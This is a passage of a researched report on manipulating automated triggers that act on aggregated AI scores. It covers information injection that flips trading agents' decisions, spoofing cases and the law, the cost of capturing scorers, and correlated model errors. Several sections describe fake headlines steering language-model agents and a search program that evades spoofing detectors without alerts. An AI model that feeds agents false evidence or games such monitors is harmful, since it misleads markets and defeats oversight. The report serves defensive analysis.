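# Manipulating automated triggers that act on aggregated AI scores

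## What is an automated trigger on an aggregated AI score, and what does manipulating it mean?

An automated trigger is a rule that starts an action when a number crosses a set threshold, without a person approving it each time. For decades, banks have used such rules to decline card payments that look too much like fraud, and brokers have used them to sell stocks that fall to a chosen price. In newer systems, the number is an aggregated score, which combines ratings from several AI models or one model's results from many sources. When the score is high enough, the system sells the stock, freezes the account or blocks the user.

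Manipulating such a trigger means changing what the models read, usually for a short time, so that the score lands on the wrong side of the threshold. That short-lived change is a push. The adversary does not need to break into anything. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe an attacker who can only post text in public places that a trading agent's news feed draws from, and who never sees the model or its instructions. They call the method information injection, which means feeding a model false but ordinary-looking content that it treats as evidence. The better-known prompt injection instead plants text that contains hidden instructions. A made-up report of a chief executive's arrest contains no instructions, but it is the kind of input the agent's operator told it to act on.

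### From input to action and back

Follow one news item through the system. It arrives as an input, alongside prices, social-media posts or whatever else the operator has connected. A scorer, meaning a model or one run of a model, turns it into a number or a vote. An aggregator then combines the numbers from all the scorers, for example by taking their mean or their median, and compares the result with the threshold T. The rule is:

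act if A(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ T

Here s₁ to sₙ are the individual scores and A is the formula that combines them. If the condition holds, the action follows. The action then changes the world that the next inputs describe, which people tend to forget.

Suppose eleven scorers rate the news about a company from 0 to 1 for danger. The aggregated score is 0.4 on a normal day, and the system sells its shares in the company when the score reaches 0.55. An adversary therefore has to raise the score by 0.15 to trigger a sale, and the number of scorers they must influence depends heavily on whether the aggregated score is a mean or a median. A large enough sale lowers the price, and news stories about the fall then go back to the scorers as new evidence of danger. Because of this feedback loop, the adversary may only have to cause the first sale.

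The loop also occurs outside share trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found the same structure in all fifteen academic trading-agent designs they examined, then traced it in medicine, law and software. An agent reads information that outsiders can write, decides and acts, and its action changes a shared environment that other agents and people read. That environment is the price in a market and the patient record in a hospital, where one agent's wrong entry becomes an input for every later reader.

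Real trading agents rarely contain an explicit formula like A. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes an agent that receives market data (prices, volume and technical indicators) and text (news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary) each day. It returns buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and two price levels at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The model merges the inputs as it processes them together. There is still a threshold, since some amount of bad news turns "hold" into "sell", but it isn't a setting that anyone, including the adversary, can look up. This gives limited protection, because Wang and Saxena wrote their false items once, without querying the agent, and two of them changed the decision on all fifteen stocks in the test.

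A push that lasts a few minutes can cause a permanent loss when a rule acts quickly and has no matching rule for reversal. Suppose the invented score is 0.4 at 10:00, 0.57 at 10:01, and 0.4 again by 10:05, and the system sells in response to the rise. Nothing in the rule undoes the sale when the score drops back, so the owner has to buy again at the current price. The sale is a lasting action, meaning one that stays in force, or that nobody can undo, after the score returns to normal. If the action were a warning label that appears only while the score is above 0.55, the label would disappear and the harm would last four minutes.

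The clearest historical case predates language-model agents. On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena recount that the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The index soon recovered, but anyone whose software had sold near the bottom would have had to pay more to buy the shares back.

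### What an adversary may want, and what is not manipulation

An adversary who wants to cause a false action must raise the score when nothing is wrong. In the invented example, planted stories about fraud raise the score from 0.4 to above 0.55, and the trigger puts a healthy holding up for sale. On a social platform, the adversary might try to get a rival suspended. The adversary may only want to cause damage, without profiting from it.

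An adversary may instead want to prevent an action that is due. For example, the company is in trouble and its score should reach 0.55, but the adversary keeps it at 0.5 with a stream of positive items. Unlike a quick spike, this push has to last as long as the danger does. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulates a version of this at an invented AI company that scores user sessions for abuse. Simulated accounts trying to copy the company's model begin with ordinary-looking traffic and start their systematic querying only later.

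There is also a cruder way to stop a due action, which is to make the system unsure. Many operators let a model act alone only when its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. *JevBreak* (2026) attacked seven AI decision systems with such a cut-off at 0.85. Attacks that failed to change the answer still dragged between 66 and 91 percent of the attacked confident decisions below the cut-off. An adversary can thus fill the reviewers' queue on purpose, and the decisions that should have gone through at once wait in it. (The number in question was one model's confidence, so this is evidence about thresholds and not about aggregation.)

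The remaining aim is to profit by choosing when the system acts. The adversary sells the shares short, a bet that they will fall, then plants the bad news, lets the agents sell, and buys back at the lower price. The adversary profits from knowing the minute of the sale, even though the system might have made the same sale the next week anyway. Wang and Saxena use this trade to argue that any change in the agent's decision is worth something to an attacker. The trade fits poorly with their own assumptions, though, because an attacker who can only post, with no capital or brokerage account, can cause the false sale but cannot profit from it this way.

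The Emulex hoax of 2000 shows the whole sequence with people as the main readers. The hoaxer sold the company's shares short, then put out a fake press release. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the release cost the company $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

Many bad automatic actions involve no adversary. Wang and Saxena compare the 2013 tweet with two other disasters often grouped with it. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes when its software sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Someone had reactivated long-unused code on one server, but nobody had fed the system false information. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large selling program met fast automated traders who passed the shares back and forth, and nearly a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes before prices recovered.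 In their reading, those traders responded correctly to what they saw and amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone.

If the eleven scorers misread a satirical article and the score hits 0.6, that is model error. If the company issues a true profit warning, the score hits 0.7, and so many similar systems sell that the price falls much further than the news warrants, that is overreaction. Even without deceit, the overshoot can be large. In simulations by Wang and Saxena, 400 agents responding to true news that a share was worth 8 percent less drove the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below its new value. Manipulation requires that a person, or a program working for one, altered the inputs in order to move the score.

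That definition is hard to apply during an event because the logs look identical in all these cases. They record that the score crossed the threshold and the action ran. Wang and Saxena argue that a defender who inspects only the content cannot tell a fabricated arrest report from a genuine one in the same form. This seems logically right to me, since the genuine report can contain the same words. The defender has to know where the report came from or wait for more information.

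### Four things to measure

The harm a manipulable trigger can do depends on how much money or effort it takes to move the score, how long the score must stay moved, how many systems react, and how easily the action can be reversed.

How much money an attacker needs depends on the kind of input. Moving a share price requires trading, but moving a news score may take a single post. How long the manipulation must last depends on how often the system reads its inputs. If a rule fires on one reading, the false item only has to be present for that reading. The decision that follows can be slow. Wang and Saxena measured more than four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which language models in several roles exchange messages. Such a system may read a false story and sell after an editor has already withdrawn it.

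Of these quantities, the number of systems that react has the least precedent. Eleven scorers inside one firm can sell the shares that firm holds, but ten thousand customers can sell together if their agents run on the same model and read the same feed, and the adversary pays for the post only once. The resulting actions also vary in how reversible they are. A platform can restore a suspended account the next morning, and a seller can buy shares back, though this costs money. A blockchain transfer is final unless the recipient chooses to return it.

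Wang and Saxena rated seven fields on properties similar to these. Only trading rated high on all of them, with crypto just behind. Payments scored lower mainly because limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer, human or machine, so a tricked agent still faces controls that text can't bypass. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who set out to study trading, but their reason for the gap is a good one.

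### Where such systems run now

Retail trading is the fastest-growing case. The American broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. By 29 September, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). A tool call can be just a price check, so this is not a count of trades, although *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described the agents as "transacting" at that rate. The company also announced agents built into its app, which Roberts reported as available to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By late October, customers held more than $250 million in the agent accounts, according to the earnings-call transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), or about $1,700 per account on the September count. The total is still small next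 to the market, despite the large number of accounts.

Several features of the product affect the risk of manipulation. Customers choose from a handful of OpenAI and Anthropic models, so many accounts share the same scorer. One optional data feed tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" about thousands of stocks, and outsiders write that chatter. A planned function called Loops is a trigger that will let an agent trade on its own whenever set conditions hold. Robinhood limits the risk by confining each agent to the money in its own account and asking the customer to approve every trade, unless the customer turns approval off. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, as Roberts notes.

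Other automated triggers resemble these from a distance, and it matters which of them really combine AI outputs.

| System | What the threshold applies to | Does it combine AI outputs? | What remains after the score recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trading agent | One model's reading of prices, news and data feeds | Yes, but inside the model, with no visible score | A completed trade |
| Panel of language models settling a prediction market | The models' verdicts on whether an event happened | Yes, openly | A payout |
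| Abuse detection at an AI company | Many requests in a session, including an average of safety scores | Yes, in part | A suspension, until staff lift it |
| Card-fraud block | Many features of one payment | Usually a single model's score | A declined payment, or a frozen card |
| Removal after user reports | A count of complaints from people | No | A hidden post, until a moderator restores it |
| Loan liquidation on a price feed | A price, often merged from several sources | No | Collateral in someone else's hands |

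Prediction market resolution is the purest example in the table, but also the least established. A prediction market pays out depending on whether an event occurred, so someone has to rule on whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) studies panels of language models for this job. Earlier systems that used a single model had reached 99.7 percent accuracy on sports questions but only 84 to 85 percent on politics and cryptocurrency. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, sends contested outcomes to a vote of people who hold a particular digital token, and *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) proposes using language models only to assist that vote.

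Abuse detection comes close to being an automated trigger on an aggregated AI score. In the pipeline Lee describes, a single request gives little evidence of abuse, so the detector analyzes whole sessions, and crossing a threshold on its output can lead to a rate limit or suspension. The company and data are invented, but the design follows common practice. Card-fraud systems mostly score one payment at a time with one model, so they have a threshold but little aggregation.

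Moderation by user report aggregates people's reports rather than AI scores. Reddit's AutoModerator, for instance, lets a community remove a post once it has gathered a set number of reports, so an attacker recruits or fakes people to report it. Blockchain lending uses neither models nor opinions. A program sells a borrower's collateral when a price feed shows that it no longer covers the loan. The lending cases still supply some of the best evidence on cost, because they are actual attacks that took place in public and involved real money. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites a figure of over $400 million lost to price-feed manipulation by protocols in this part of finance in 2022 alone.

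A related case shows how little it can take to raise an average. *ERC-8004* is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains along with ratings of their work, and an agent's reputation is the mean of the ratings submitted. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that on each chain it studied, the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach a score of 90. These ratings are about AI systems and do not come from them, but the mean is calculated the same way.

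Most of the hard evidence on manipulation comes from markets, but the comparison has limits. A price aggregates what buyers and sellers do, and an adversary must trade, or at least risk trading, to move it. Other people then make money by trading the opposite way, which pulls the price back. If eleven models misjudge a company for five minutes and trigger a sale, traders can profit from correcting the price afterward, but nobody profits from correcting the models. Market evidence therefore probably overstates the cost of manipulating a score built from text. It may also overstate how far the damage spreads, since a moderation system that wrongly blocks one user doesn't go on to block others as a result.

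Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them so that others misread supply and demand, is a borderline case. Wang and Saxena leave it out of their study because it targets the workings of an exchange rather than an agent's reasoning, but the agent they test takes prices and volumes as inputs. A spoofer's false orders can directly reach a trigger that reads market data, so past spoofing cases apply to it with little adjustment. They are only an analogy for triggers that read just news or user behaviour.

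## What did convicted spoofers do, and does the law reach the same conduct elsewhere?

Spoofing is the best-documented way to push an aggregated number briefly, because exchanges log every order and courts have published what the spoofers did. The number in these cases is the balance of buy and sell orders on an exchange, and the programs that act on it don't have to use AI.

### The order book as an aggregated score

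An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Each order has a price and a quantity. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price any seller will take is the best offer, and the gap between them is the spread. Traders can see the waiting orders, or at least those closest to the current price, but not who placed them. They can cancel their own orders any time before someone accepts them.

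If many more contracts are waiting on the buying side than on the selling side, the price will probably rise soon, and a program can trade on that without knowing anything about the product. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, a study of controls on AI trading agents, write the balance as

I = (B − A) / max(1, B + A)

where B is the quantity waiting to buy and A the quantity waiting to sell. The result runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to +1, when there are only buyers. Like the mean of eleven scorers, it merges many separate inputs into one number that a program can compare with a threshold. Suppose 120 contracts are waiting on each side, so that I is 0. One trader who adds 184 contracts to the selling side moves it to −0.43 without having sold anything.

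How much an imbalance in the order book matters depends on the market. Nandi and colleagues studied five large Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. When the book went from balanced to all buyers, the predicted price rise within one second was about 0.35 of half the bid-ask spread for Intel and 0.48 for Microsoft. For Apple, Amazon and Google, which had much wider spreads, it was at most 0.03. These predictions are based on all orders, and the price may react less to orders that traders don't mean to honour.

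### Coscia's program

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August. A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The opinion describes one round of his trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper on a later date at a price fixed now.

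Coscia's software placed a small, real order to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then much larger orders to buy at prices that climbed toward it. The order book now showed strong and rising demand, and somebody bought the five contracts. The software then reversed the process. It placed a real order to buy five contracts one price step lower, placed orders to sell 184 contracts, and bought when the price dipped. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him one price step on five contracts.

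He did not want anyone to accept the large orders, since a single one could commit him to as much as $50 million. The programs therefore cancelled them in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- another trader had accepted part of a large order;
- the small order on the other side had gone through completely.

The time limit and the partial-fill rule kept Coscia from having to honour the false orders. The remaining condition cancelled them once the small orders had filled. He set no such conditions on the small orders.

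Coscia repeated the round tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, an average of about three dollars per large order. His victims were mostly other fast traders. A witness from the trading firm Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from XTX Markets put his firm's total loss at probably "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The trial judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison.

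Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy, which Park understood as a way to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". Coscia was therefore trying to set off other people's automated triggers. The order book returned to normal within a second, but the trades stood, and the firms on the other side were left with contracts they had bought too high or sold too low.

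### The same trick in other hands

Navinder Sarao's scheme ran for much longer. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted using an automated program, among other techniques, to manipulate futures on the S&P 500 index from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year* describes how he worked from his parents' house in west London, using software called NAVTrader to place enormous sell orders and quickly cancel them. Traders call this layering when the false orders sit at several prices at once, which makes the selling seem to come from many people. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, the federal crime of fraud by electronic communication, and one of spoofing.

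His illegal profits came to about $12.9 million, and Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the American futures regulator was seeking more than $38 million. The original 22 charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years. He served four months in a London jail and then received one year of home detention, because he had helped the government find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). (Whether his orders helped cause the 2010 crash is in dispute.)

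Spoofing doesn't require a fast program. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan, typed in their orders by hand, as did their former colleague Christopher Jordan. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan* (2025) upheld all three convictions. The exchange lets traders show a large order only in small pieces, so the men could hide the size of their real orders while leaving the false order on the other side in full view. A colleague recalled Smith explaining that "size moves the market". Jordan told an FBI agent that he had spoofed partly to outperform the algorithms.

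The newest case comes closest to manipulating an aggregated score in the strict sense. Mingran Wang, who founded a small hedge fund in California, pleaded guilty to securities fraud, the Justice Department announced on 25 June 2026. He targeted thinly traded American certificates for shares in more than 150 foreign companies and moved their national best bid and offer, which combines the quotes from many exchanges into one official pair of prices.

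The complaint from the SEC (2026), the American securities regulator, describes two days of trading in the certificates of the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor. On the morning of 23 January 2023, Wang placed nine sell orders within half a minute, each for 100 shares, or about $700 of stock. The national best offer fell from $7.38 to $7.04. He then bought 4,400 shares through a different broker at about $6.87, the midpoint between the official bid and the offer he had just pushed down. The next day he pushed the bid up and sold everything. He made about $1,270, and his trades made up the entire volume in that stock on both days.

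Combining quotes from many exchanges gave no protection here, since the best offer is the lowest on any exchange and a single order can set it. Over three years he did this more than 3,000 times and took in about $1.3 million, which he agreed to forfeit. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that he faced at most five years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for 30 September 2026. In the parallel civil case, he agreed that for five years he would show the court papers to any broker he used.

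### Cases that prosecutors lost

The trading pattern alone does not settle a case. Prosecutors accused André Flotron, a former UBS trader, of placing a small order in precious metals futures, then an order at least ten times as large on the other side, and cancelling the large order seconds after the small one was at least partly filled. The JPMorgan traders' pattern was nearly the same. Law360's *Ex-UBS Trader Acquitted Of Spoofing Scheme* reports that a judge had thrown out six counts of fraud and spoofing because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong place. That left one charge of conspiracy, which requires an agreement with somebody else, and he was acquitted. The JPMorgan jury also acquitted Smith and Nowak of conspiracy but convicted them on every other charge.

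The government charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had developed software that made it easier for the London trader Sarao to spoof, with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy mid-trial for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed on anything, and the jury then split ten to two in his favour on the spoofing counts (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019). Prosecutors chose not to retry him. If a customer used a company's general-purpose trading agent to spoof, the company would presumably be further from guilt than Thakkar, who had built his tool for the man who misused it.

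### How courts infer an intent to cancel

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, bans spoofing by name. Cancelling an order is still legal. Whether the trader committed a crime depends on what they intended when they placed the order, which a jury has to infer from the evidence they left.

The strongest statistical evidence compares two kinds of orders placed by the same trader. The figures below come from the two Seventh Circuit opinions. Coscia's are based on orders, and the JPMorgan traders' are based on contracts.

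| Trader | Small or genuine orders that traded | Large or false orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Smith, sampled episodes | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak, sampled episodes | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Prosecutors also showed that only 0.57 percent of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Park testified about what he had built, and three of Smith and Nowak's former colleagues admitted to spoofing and testified that they had watched the two men do it. Mingran Wang had written on his own computer that the "[m]ost important thing is to hide".

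Coscia objected that the law was too vague to be constitutional. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his cancellations from theirs. The objection has some force, because a firm that offers to buy and sell all day must withdraw its prices whenever the market moves, so it too cancels nearly all of its orders.

The court answered that Congress had so plainly forbidden Coscia's own conduct that he could not object on behalf of a hypothetical honest trader. It added that the intent requirement protects honest traders anyway. Some lawful trading orders have conditions attached, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The person who places one wants the trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. Smith and Nowak later made a narrower argument, that they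 had meant to cancel only if the order on the other side went through. The Seventh Circuit replied that the purpose when placing the order is what counts, and that waiting for the genuine order to trade is the whole point of spoofing.

This answer works well in a courtroom, where a prosecutor must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, but it is less helpful to a surveillance program, which has data on orders and not on intentions. Coscia's account stood out less for its cancellation rate than for having two different rates. An exchange compliance director testified that traders normally use roughly one order size, with one cancellation rate. Detecting the difference requires both halves of the trading record, and each of Mingran Wang's brokers had only one half.

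Evidence from people will also be scarcer when the trader is a trained model. Nandi and colleagues mention that the computer scientist David Byrd has already trained a simulated trader that learned to spoof by trial and error. With such a system, there is no programmer like Park to testify about a decoy, and the owner may never have asked for one. If the owner noticed the pattern and let it run, a prosecutor would have some evidence of intent. If nobody noticed, it is hard to say whose intent the jury should look for.

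### Searching for a way around the rules

*TradeGauntlet* tests surveillance directly. Nandi and colleagues built a simulated exchange with one account under test and artificial traders around it. The price responds to the imbalance I, so false orders can move it. The exchange has two types of control: gates, which reject an order before it reaches the book, and detectors, which check orders afterwards and raise alerts. The main alerts fire when an account cancels large orders close to the market price shortly after trading on the other side, whether the size is in one order, split across several, or spread over several prices. Another fires when the account trades with itself.

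In a simulated market with no gate, a fixed spoofing script gained 12.06 tick-lots per session (a tick-lot is one price step on one lot, the simulator's unit of quantity) and raised an alert in all 100 sessions. A simple search program then tried 40 random strategies and 40 small changes, scoring each by its gain minus a heavy penalty for alerts. In 100 sessions that the search had not seen, the chosen strategy gained 9.78 tick-lots per session, about 81 percent of the script's gain, and raised no alerts.

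The 81 percent figure comes from a deliberately harsh setting, in which prices react two to three times as strongly as measured for Intel and Microsoft. With the measured reactions, the search kept a little under half of the script's gain, still without alerts. The gain is the difference between what a strategy earns in a market that reacts to displayed orders and in one that doesn't. The strategies still lost money overall because they kept paying the spread.

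When the strategies were replayed on real price movements from 2012 with no gate in place, alerts returned in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. A new search on the real prices cut that to three or four sessions, but in the harsh setting it gave up about 70 percent of the gain.

A detector trained on examples did much better than the written rules. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the searched strategies, but it had been trained on random strategies from the same family, so this is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of an honest dealer that often replaced its prices. The size of the gain doesn't distinguish honest dealers from the searched strategies either, since one honest, patient dealer in the simulation gained more from the price reaction than any searched strategy did.

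The gates helped unevenly. Limiting how much an account could display at once to twice the normal quantity at the best prices cut the best gains the searches found by 37 to 44 percent. When only orders near the market price had an effect, the cut was between 0 and 24 percent. The cap also made one of the alerts impossible to trigger, because that alert needs three times the normal quantity. A firm with such a cap could truthfully report that the alert had never fired, but this would not show whether its detector works.

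In 1,680 sessions with ordinary trading tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 triggered no spoofing alerts, and every alert they did trigger came from an agent trading with itself. When asked to design strategies that would evade the rules, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. The researchers point out that these results don't limit what a person or a search program can find, as their own search shows.

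### Pushes on scores that are not markets

In financial markets, American law covers false information as well as false orders. On 1 June 2026 prosecutors won a conviction of Andrew Left, who published investment recommendations as Citron Research, for a scheme that combined online commentary with trading and made over $21 million. *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation* (Herzinger, Bondi et al., 2026) reports 13 counts and a possible 25 years in prison. It seems to make little difference whether the reader is a person or a machine, since Coscia's targets were algorithms. Somebody who plants a false story for trading agents and trades on the result risks the same charges as Left.

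Outside markets, the closest applicable law is wire fraud, which prosecutors have also used against spoofers. Jordan was convicted only of wire fraud, for trading that ended in August 2010, before there was any history of prosecuting spoofing as a separate crime. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, a trial judge in the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument that wire fraud requires an express false statement. An order can deceive without one because it implies that its owner wants to trade. By the same reasoning, a hundred fake accounts that all complain about one user imply that a hundred people have a complaint.

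The Supreme Court reads the fraud statutes as punishing only schemes that aim at money or property. The traders in the Seventh Circuit case met that test because they tricked others into contracts. Among the automated systems described earlier, using false evidence to make a panel of AI models settle a prediction market the wrong way also meets it, because the deceiver wins a payout. Getting a rival's account suspended does not fit well, because the platform hands nothing over to the person who deceived it. The same is true of getting someone's post hidden, or getting their card blocked out of spite.

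The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks that even the spoofing decisions go too far. It argues that it is odd to call a spoofer's order a false statement, because the spoofer must honour the order if somebody accepts it in time. It also suggests that defendants argue that spoofing takes only information from its victims, and that information about supply and demand may not count as property. The Seventh Circuit rejected the first kind of reasoning, and defendants who use the second would still have to account for ending up with other people's money. The property argument is much stronger in moderation or abuse detection, where the deceived party often loses only a correct decision.

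Computer crime law is a possible alternative, but it centres on breaking in. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorization, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), asking whether the user entered parts of a computer that were off limits. The people who hijacked the Associated Press account in 2013 did break in, but somebody who posts a false story on a public forum, where an AI model later scores it, has not entered anything closed to them.

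Another part of the statute covers intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by sending information, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a planted story harms the integrity of a score. The defence would reply that the system was built to accept that kind of input and processed it correctly. The text does not clearly favour either side.

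That leaves the operator's own rules, which are strong at exchanges. The Chicago exchange group where Smith, Nowak and Jordan traded requires every order to represent a real intention to trade, and it can trace each order to an account even though other traders can't. A social platform can ban fake accounts and false complaints, but the usual penalty is losing the account, which is a small loss to someone who made it for the manipulation. A news feed that gathers text from the open web may have no agreement with the writers. The victim can sue for defamation if the story is false and the author can be found.

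Legal coverage is weakest for manipulation that uses only true statements. For example, an adversary could keep a troubled company's danger score below the threshold by steadily posting accurate good news. Unless the adversary also trades on the result or hides who is behind the posts, it is hard to name an American law that clearly forbids this.

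## What does it cost to push an aggregated score past its threshold?

An adversary whom nobody can trace may ignore the legal risk of pushing a score past its threshold. The other costs depend on how the system combines its scores, and simple arithmetic explains a good part of them.

### Capturing scorers one at a time

Take the eleven scorers that each rate a company's danger at 0.4 on a normal day, with a sale at 0.55. Call a scorer captured if the adversary controls its output, and suppose that captured scorers report 1.0, the highest possible score. With k of them captured, the mean is

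0.4 + 0.6 × k / 11

Capturing two of the eleven scorers raises the mean to 0.509, and capturing a third raises it to 0.564, which triggers the sale. The median is the sixth-highest score, so it stays at 0.4 until the adversary has captured six scorers, when it jumps to 1.0. If every capture costs the same, pushing the median past the threshold costs twice as much as pushing the mean past it.

The mean is weaker because a more extreme score moves it further. Here the ceiling of 1.0 limits how far one scorer can move it. Without a ceiling, a single captured scorer could trigger the sale by reporting 2.05.

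Many systems also average over time. Suppose the trigger acts on the average of the last ten one-minute scores. An adversary who holds the aggregated score at 1.0 raises this average to 0.52 after two minutes and 0.58 after three, so crossing the threshold takes three minutes. Someone who controls fewer scorers can push for longer instead. If each one-minute score is the mean across scorers, the number of captured scorers multiplied by the number of minutes has to reach 28, which could mean all eleven for three minutes, six for five minutes, or three for all ten.

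After a three-minute push, the time average stays at 0.58 until the first pushed minute drops out of the window, so it is above the threshold for eight minutes in a row. Averaging also delays the response to real trouble. If the true score rises to 0.6 and stays there, the system takes eight minutes to sell.

### How many scorers eleven are worth

These counts assume that the adversary has to win over the scorers separately. If they all read the same news and react to it in the same way, one item can win over all of them. Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the effective number of scorers, which is how many independent scorers a group of correlated ones is worth. Averaging n independent scorers divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors of each pair have correlation r, averaging divides the variance only by

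n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and this is the effective number. It equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, eleven scorers are worth 11/9, or about 1.2. Adding more of them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. It comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Forty copies were worth no more than five, and the market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, about the same as one copy alone (70.2 percent).

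Much of the overlap appeared in a late stage of training, when developers tune a model toward answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, so shared mistakes were probably more common than they would be on news about companies.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Two runs of the same model scattered almost independently around that model's usual answer, so averaging many runs removes the scatter but not the model's own error. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme items.

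Using better models may not help either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5.

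| Scorers | Mean correlation of errors | What eleven like them would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Fifteen different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Small models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
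| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

A correlation of 0.8 is thus at the high end of what researchers have measured, but moving down the table adds only two or three scorers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

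Studies disagree about whether using models from several companies reduces the overlap between judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies overlapped about as much (0.42) as models from one company (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models did reduce overlap. Six leading models and five small ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, though their majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the best three models alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

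Two other results are relevant to systems that act on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law correctly 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to a mispriced share, it found that the remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models.

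All of this evidence concerns mistakes on test questions with no adversary present. The effective number measures the variance of an average, not how many scorers an adversary must capture. Still, an item that misleads one model will probably mislead its near-copies, and an adversary can choose the item. Wang and Saxena tested three models from three developers, and all three sold their whole position after the same fake headline.

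In the eleven-scorer example, an adversary who would otherwise have to capture six scorers can instead post one story that raises every score from 0.4 to 0.55, which brings both the mean and the median to the threshold. A median protects against a few bad scorers but not against a bad input that all of them read, so giving the scorers different sources matters at least as much as using different models.

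### Price feeds, where the cost is known in dollars

The best-studied case of paying to move an aggregated number is blockchain lending. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, cannot look up outside prices, so it relies on a feed called an oracle. One cheap source for the feed is a trading pool.

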